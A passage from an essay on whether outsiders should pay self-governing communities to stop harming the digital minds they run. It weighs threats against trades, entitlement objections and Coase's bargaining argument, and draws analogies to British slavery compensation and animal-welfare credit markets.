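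Any such system would have to separate threats from trades, so its judges would need to know what a community would have done if nobody had been willing to pay. Communities could start with the clearest cases by agreeing, for example, that no contract-enforcing AI system may bind anyone to an act that leaves them worse off and whose only purpose is to hurt others. This rule would still allow honest trades, but it would miss extortionists who could show some small benefit from the harm.

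The communities that profit from threats would also have to accept the rules. Many might accept them out of caution, since most groups value something that others could easily destroy, such as a shrine or an archive. A community with little to lose in this way would have the least reason to sign and could threaten others without much fear of retaliation.

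## Should anyone have to pay for a mind to be spared?

A rule against threats would stop a community from hurting minds just to collect a ransom. It would not end harm A, which the community causes to save money. Concerned parties would still have to pay at least 2 units per mind to stop it, and many people would say that they shouldn't have to. On this view, paying a community to stop tormenting a mind treats tormenting it as a right that the community can sell.

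We would not accept such a deal for a child. If a father demanded a monthly fee for not burning his daughter, the authorities would take her away and prosecute him. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that two beings have the same moral status if they function in the same way and have the same conscious experience, even if one has a brain and the other runs on a computer. They suggest the same for beings that differ only in how they came into existence. These principles would extend our reasoning about the child to some created minds. Many digital minds will differ from humans in other ways, so our duties to them may differ too. But a community that ran an exact copy of a human mind could not justify a fee on the grounds that it had made the copy or owned the hardware.

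Nozick opened *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* by declaring that individuals have rights and "there are things no person or group may do to them." He treated rights as *side constraints*, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, however good. These constraints also limit what owners may do with their property. In his example, I may leave my knife wherever I like, but not in your chest. He was less sure about animals, and discussed a view on which people have such rights but an animal's suffering may be weighed against benefits to others. Someone who held that view might class the simplest created minds with animals.

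Other philosophers object to particular markets even when buyer and seller are both willing. In *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* (2010), Debra Satz argues that a market is suspect if it does extreme harm, exploits someone's desperate need, or affects people who understand little or depend on others to bargain for them. A created mind may never learn that anyone is bargaining over it, and it suffers if no deal is reached.

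The objection is stronger against the arrangement than against the person who pays. Someone who pays a kidnapper doesn't concede that the kidnapper owned the hostage. But if courts enforced the contract and everyone came to regard the payments as the community's normal income, they would be treating the torment as the community's property.

### The confectioner and the doctor

*The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) gives a reason to think that who holds a right may matter less than it seems. One of its examples is an English court case about a confectioner who had used one of his mortars in the same place for more than 60 years. The doctor next door built a consulting room against the confectioner's kitchen, and the noise stopped him from listening to his patients' chests. The court ordered the confectioner to stop.

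Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the ruling would decide only who had to pay, not whether the machinery kept running. Suppose the machinery adds £300 a year to the confectioner's income and takes £200 from the doctor's. If the doctor has the right to silence, the confectioner can pay him £250 to put up with the noise. If the confectioner has the right to make noise, the machinery also keeps running, because the doctor can't profitably offer more than £200 to stop it and the confectioner would lose £300. If the noise cost the doctor £400 instead, the machinery would stop under either ruling.

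Coase saw such harms as reciprocal. Protecting the doctor harms the confectioner, so the problem is to avoid the more serious harm.

His result holds only if bargaining is free and there are no *wealth effects*, that is, if what the right is worth to people does not depend on who owns it at first. Suppose the law gives each of the community's 1,000 created minds a right not to suffer harm A or harm B. A trustee may waive the right in return for a payment that benefits the mind, but would accept no less than 20 units a year for harm A and 60 for harm B.

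| | The community may cause the harm | The mind has a right against it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm A (costs 2 to remove) | Ends. Buyers pay between 2 and 10 | Ends. The community bears the cost of 2 |
| Harm B (costs 50 to remove) | Continues. Buyers offer only 10 | Ends. The community would pay at most 50 for permission, and the trustee wants 60 |

Coase's result holds for harm A, where the right changes only who pays. For harm B, the right determines whether the mind suffers.

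The doctor was bargaining over his own income, so his loss counted in full whichever way the court ruled. Without a right, the created mind's loss counts only for the 10 units that outsiders are willing to pay to prevent it. If the mind has a right, its trustee can ask for enough to make up for the pain. If the trustee would have settled for 10, the community could have bought permission for 30, and harm B would have continued with or without the right, as Coase's argument predicts.

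A similar gap can appear even when people bargain for themselves. Someone with £1,000 in savings can't offer a torturer more than that to leave her alone, but she might refuse £1 million to let him torture her. A created mind that owns nothing has no money to offer for being spared.

The right can matter even for harm A when budgets are limited. Suppose the community ran 3,000 minds. With 5,000 units a year, the concerned parties could protect at most 2,500 of them, even at the lowest price the community would accept. If the minds had a right, the community would have to spend 6,000 units to protect them all.

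Coase also noticed that a cattle-raiser might enlarge his herd just so that the farmer next door would pay him more to reduce it. He called such manoeuvres preliminaries to an agreement and said they don't affect the final outcome. That is reasonable when the harm is trampled crops, but if a community ran its minds in pain to get a better price, the preliminaries would themselves be the kind of harm that the buyers wanted to prevent.

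Enforcing the right could also lead the community to stop creating these minds. Removing harm B from all 1,000 would cost the community 50,000 units a year, and if the minds were worth less than that to it, it would stop creating them. Someone with a suffering-focused view would see no loss in this, but someone who thought the minds' lives were good overall, despite harm B, might.

A right that a trustee can sell also protects a mind only up to a price. If a community gained 70 units from harm B, it could buy permission for 65. Only the protected person's consent could lift Nozick's side constraints. Anyone who thinks a trustee can't consent to torture on a mind's behalf would want a right that nobody could sell.

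### Britain pays the slave owners

When the British government ended slavery in the West Indies, it paid the people who were committing the wrong. History of Parliament's *1833 Slavery Abolition Act* (2024) reports that slave owners were to receive £20 million for the loss of their "property", equal to 40 percent of government spending that year. The people they had enslaved received no compensation. Only children under six were to go free at once. Adults had to keep working for their former owners without pay for up to six years, under a system called apprenticeship, which ended early, on 1 August 1838.

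*The collection of slavery compensation, 1835–43*, a Bank of England working paper, describes the compensation as part of the compromise that helped to secure abolition. It puts the sum at almost £2 billion in 2022 prices and the number of people emancipated at more than 800,000. That is about £25 per person in the money of the time. According to The National Archives' *1833 Abolition of Slavery Act and compensation claims*, the government did not finish repaying the resulting debt until 2015.

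Historians have judged the terms harshly. The Understanding Slavery Initiative calls the law a moderate measure, because it compensated the owners instead of the people whose unpaid labour had built up Britain's wealth. It adds that the planters were promised some continuing control over the people they had to free. Proposed vagrancy laws would have punished former slaves who tried to leave a plantation, and other rules would have stopped them from owning more land than a garden plot. In *The Price of Emancipation*, Draper used the compensation records, effectively a complete census of slave owners, to show how common slave-ownership was among the British elite. Some of the most influential people in public life therefore stood to gain from the payments.

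Paying slave owners for emancipation helped to free hundreds of thousands of people, but it also wrongly recognized those people in law as the owners' property. A similar compromise could be far worse for created minds. If a host community insisted on a six-year transition, a mind running 1,000 times faster than a human one would experience it as 6,000 years.

Concerned parties could ask for better terms than Parliament got. If they pay 4 units per mind, the community spends 2 on removing harm A and keeps 2. The contract could require the community to spend 1 of those 2 on something the mind would enjoy, leaving a profit of 1. It could also state that the payment recognises no right to cause the harm, though a community that cared about its reputation might charge more to agree to this.

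### Why pay anyway?

If the concerned parties refuse to pay on principle, the minds go on suffering harm A and gain no right. The entitlement objection shows that the community ought to bear the cost, but it doesn't show that the buyers act wrongly by paying when nobody can make the community pay.

Ord argues that people who believe in side constraints can usually accept moral trades. A constraint against tormenting minds forbids them from doing it themselves, but paying someone else to stop doesn't break it. They may care more about not doing wrong themselves than about changing what others do, but someone who thinks it wrong to make animals suffer presumably sees at least some value in persuading others to stop. Ord adds that society already gives people selfish reasons to behave well, such as the threat of prison for murder, and that we don't value the lives this saves any less.

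Payment might even improve the community's character. Ord borrows Aristotle's idea that people become just by doing what is just, even if they begin for the wrong reasons. Someone who gives up meat as part of a trade might gradually become more compassionate. Ord offers this as a reason for virtue ethicists to approve of moral trade, not as a measured effect. Similarly, a community that ran its minds gently for money might come to care about them. Or it might come to see gentleness as a service it sells, and withdraw it as soon as the payments stopped.

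The practical case for trade is stronger. A law that protects created minds needs the support of people who believe those minds matter, but a trade can begin without that support. Paul, for example, gave up meat while still believing that animals have no moral importance. Similarly, a community that thinks its created minds feel nothing might accept payment to spare them, even if it considers the buyers foolish.

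A right also needs someone to enforce it. In a world of self-governing communities with no common authority, the communities that caused the most suffering could ignore a declaration of the rights of created minds. They would have more reason to consider an offer of something they wanted in exchange for sparing those minds.

### A market in welfare

Where a law does exist, trade can go further than the law requires. Someone who eats meat can pay extra for a product with a welfare label, but a vegan who cares more about farm animals has no such product to buy. *The market for animal welfare* (Lusk, 2011) proposed selling animal welfare separately from meat, milk and eggs, so that anyone could pay a farmer to treat animals better.

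An auditor would first give each farm a welfare score from 0 to 1, based on such things as food, space and nests. The zero point would be the lowest standard for which buyers were willing to give any credit. The number of units a farm could sell would be

number of animals × welfare score × adjustment factor

where the adjustment factor lets buyers mark a farm down for things the score leaves out. In one of Lusk's examples, a farm has 8,000 hens and a score of 0.92, but too few workers for so many birds, which gives it an adjustment factor of 0.85. It can sell 6,256 units a year. Buyers and farmers would post offers on an electronic exchange. If a farmer accepted a bid of $0.40 for 750 units, he would receive $300.

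Lusk describes a model that scores the welfare of pigs from 0 to 10 by combining 37 features of a farm, and its scores closely match experts' opinions. A typical system that keeps sows in individual crates scores 0.66, and an enhanced pasture system scores 9.89. Nobody could yet build such a scale for digital minds, because nobody knows which of their internal states are unpleasant.

Lusk thinks paying for results can work better than banning particular methods. In 2008, Californians passed a measure that campaigners hoped would end cages for laying hens. It required only enough room for the animals to extend their limbs fully, and one large egg producer responded by installing bigger cages. A law banning one painful training algorithm might similarly lead a host community to adopt another. A buyer who paid for the minds' measured welfare would have no reason to care which algorithm the community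 used.

He expects animal welfare groups to object that they shouldn't have to pay for suffering that others cause. He replies that political campaigns cost money too, and that supporters of the California measure spent $5.2 million on publicity. He answers those who think welfare should never be for sale by saying that the meat market already determines how farm animals live. This is a good reply to someone choosing between the meat market and a market in welfare, but not to someone who thinks neither should determine how animals live.

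Lusk's formula would have a serious gap if it were applied to created minds. A farm with dreadful conditions scores zero rather than a negative number, so a community could run a million contented copies of a simple mind, sell the units, and keep tormenting 1,000 others in a separate program. Lusk accepts that his market would slightly increase the number of animals, and sees nothing wrong with that if they live well. But minds are so easy to copy that the increase might be enormous. One remedy is his adjustment factor, which he suggests setting to zero for any farm that uses a practice the buyers find abhorrent, so that the farm can't sell any units until it stops. If buyers did the same for any community that caused harm B, the community would lose all its income from contented minds for as long as it kept the tormented ones.

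Nobody has built Lusk's market in full. A later post that takes up his idea is titled *The current market price for animal welfare is zero*. Cage-free credits, which reward egg producers for meeting welfare standards, may be the closest thing in use. Poultry World's *Groundbreaking sourcing strategy to achieve cage-free commitments* reports that companies such as Kellanova and PizzaExpress buy these credits to close gaps in their own supply of cage-free eggs.

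Campaigners treat the credits as a temporary measure. Compassion in Food Business' *Position note on cage-free credits* (2024) accepts them only if a company switches to buying cage-free eggs within three years. Foodservice Footprint's *Egg challenge not quite cracked* reports that only 31 of the 49 British companies that campaigners tracked had eliminated caged-hen eggs from all their products. The campaigners concluded that voluntary action would not be enough to change the whole industry. By then, both the European Union and the United Kingdom had pledged to phase out cages for laying hens.

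### A guaranteed minimum with trade above it

Lusk also considers a compulsory version of his market, modelled on pollution permits. A regulator would set a minimum welfare standard, and farms that fell below it would have to buy allowances from farms that exceeded it. This would answer much of the entitlement objection, because those who caused the suffering would pay. But a community that found harm B profitable enough could buy allowances and continue. To prevent this, the law would also need a minimum that applied even to those who bought allowances.

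In the worked example, such a minimum would let the buyers help more minds with the same money. Removing harm B would cost the community 5 units for each of 400 minds and 80 for each of the other 600. If the buyers spend 4,000 of their 5,000 units on ending harm A, the remaining 1,000 can relieve only 142 minds of harm B at a price of 7 each. If the law banned harm A at the community's expense, the buyers could relieve all 400 for 2,800 and have 2,200 left.

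A law against harm B would do even more. The buyers could then pay to end harm A, and none of the 1,000 minds would suffer either harm. Trade tends to end the harms that are cheap to end, so a legal minimum is most valuable when it covers severe harms that are expensive to end. But communities would fight hardest against bans on those harms. A ban on harm B would cost this community 50,000 units a year, 25 times as much as a ban on harm A.

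A general minimum could also protect classes of minds that nobody would pay for, and it would remove some of the worst threats. It would make counterfactual trust easier, since buyers would know what a community had to do anyway and could pay only for protection beyond that.

However, trade can make a legal minimum harder to introduce. Before any deal, a ban on harm A would cost the community 2,000 units a year. Once the community sells relief at 4 units per mind, it makes a profit of 2,000 a year. A ban would turn that profit into a loss of 2,000, so the community now has 4,000 units a year at stake and twice as much reason to oppose the law. Buyers could reduce the problem by signing short contracts and refusing to renew them, much as campaigners limit cage-free credits to three years. But if the law never passed, the minds would lose their protection when the contracts ended.

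### Buying a rule once

Concerned parties could instead pay a community once to adopt a permanent rule, as Parliament paid the slave owners. Removing harm A from 1,000 minds costs the community 2,000 units a year. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a single payment of 40,000 would cover that cost indefinitely, as long as the number of minds stayed the same. If the concerned parties borrowed the 40,000 and repaid it from their budget of 5,000 a year, they would clear the debt in about 11 years and could then spend their whole budget on other minds.

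The community would want somewhat more than 40,000, because it would gain nothing at that price. Still, the buyers would not have to keep paying for what they think the minds were owed all along, and the rule would stay in force after the buyers died or lost interest.

But once the community had been paid, it would have no future payments to lose by breaking the rule. Parliament could pay in advance because it had the power to enforce the law. Without a common authority, the buyers would need a large deposit or a contract that the community could not break. New communities would not have signed the agreement, and each might expect its own payment.

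A rule could also be part of a wider settlement in which nobody pays the tormentors specifically. Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide the future's resources between humans and digital minds that get far more wellbeing from the same resources. Humans could have everything, the digital minds could have everything, or the digital minds could have 99.99 percent and humans 0.01 percent. For someone who wants the greatest total wellbeing, the third option is about 99.99 percent as good as giving the digital minds everything. From an ordinary human point of view, it might also be more than 90 percent as desirable as humans having everything, because the total resources would be so vast.

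They argue that any such consensus should include measures against producing extreme misery with few resources, even if humans have to give something up, since humanity can thrive without such misery and many moral views treat preventing it as extremely important. In a settlement like this, a host community would give up harm B while others made their own concessions, and it would receive a share of the gains. That share would be harder to describe as a fee for not tormenting anyone. But each community would still have to prefer the settlement to staying out of it, so those with the most to lose from the rule would probably demand a larger share.

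### What else would the majority ban?

An authority strong enough to protect created minds could also use that power for other purposes. Forethought warns that under majority rule, the majority could ban activities or goods that it doesn't especially value but that a minority values highly. It adds that even in a democracy, people may vote mainly to show loyalty to their social group.

Suppose 100 communities vote on whether to ban all simulated wildernesses, including painless ones. Sixty of them find the wildernesses distasteful and would each gain 1 unit from a ban. The other 40 love them and would each lose 10. The ban passes, although it does 400 units of harm for 60 units of benefit. If the communities could trade votes, the 40 could pay 11 of the others 2 units each to change sides. They would keep their wildernesses for 22 units, but they would be paying for something they may think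 nobody had a right to take.

The majority might even ban the development of sentient AI, as most Americans in the AIMS survey favoured. A ban would prevent a great deal of suffering if it worked, so people focused on reducing suffering might welcome it. But it would thwart anyone who wanted to fill a galaxy with happy minds, and it might push less scrupulous makers to work in secret, where neither inspectors nor buyers could find them.

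One safeguard would be to give the common authority a short, fixed list of powers, such as preventing severe suffering and enforcing contracts, and leave everything else to the communities and to trade. But someone would still have to decide which minds can suffer severely. If a majority believed that game characters feel nothing, the protection against severe suffering would not cover them, and they would again depend on someone being willing to pay.
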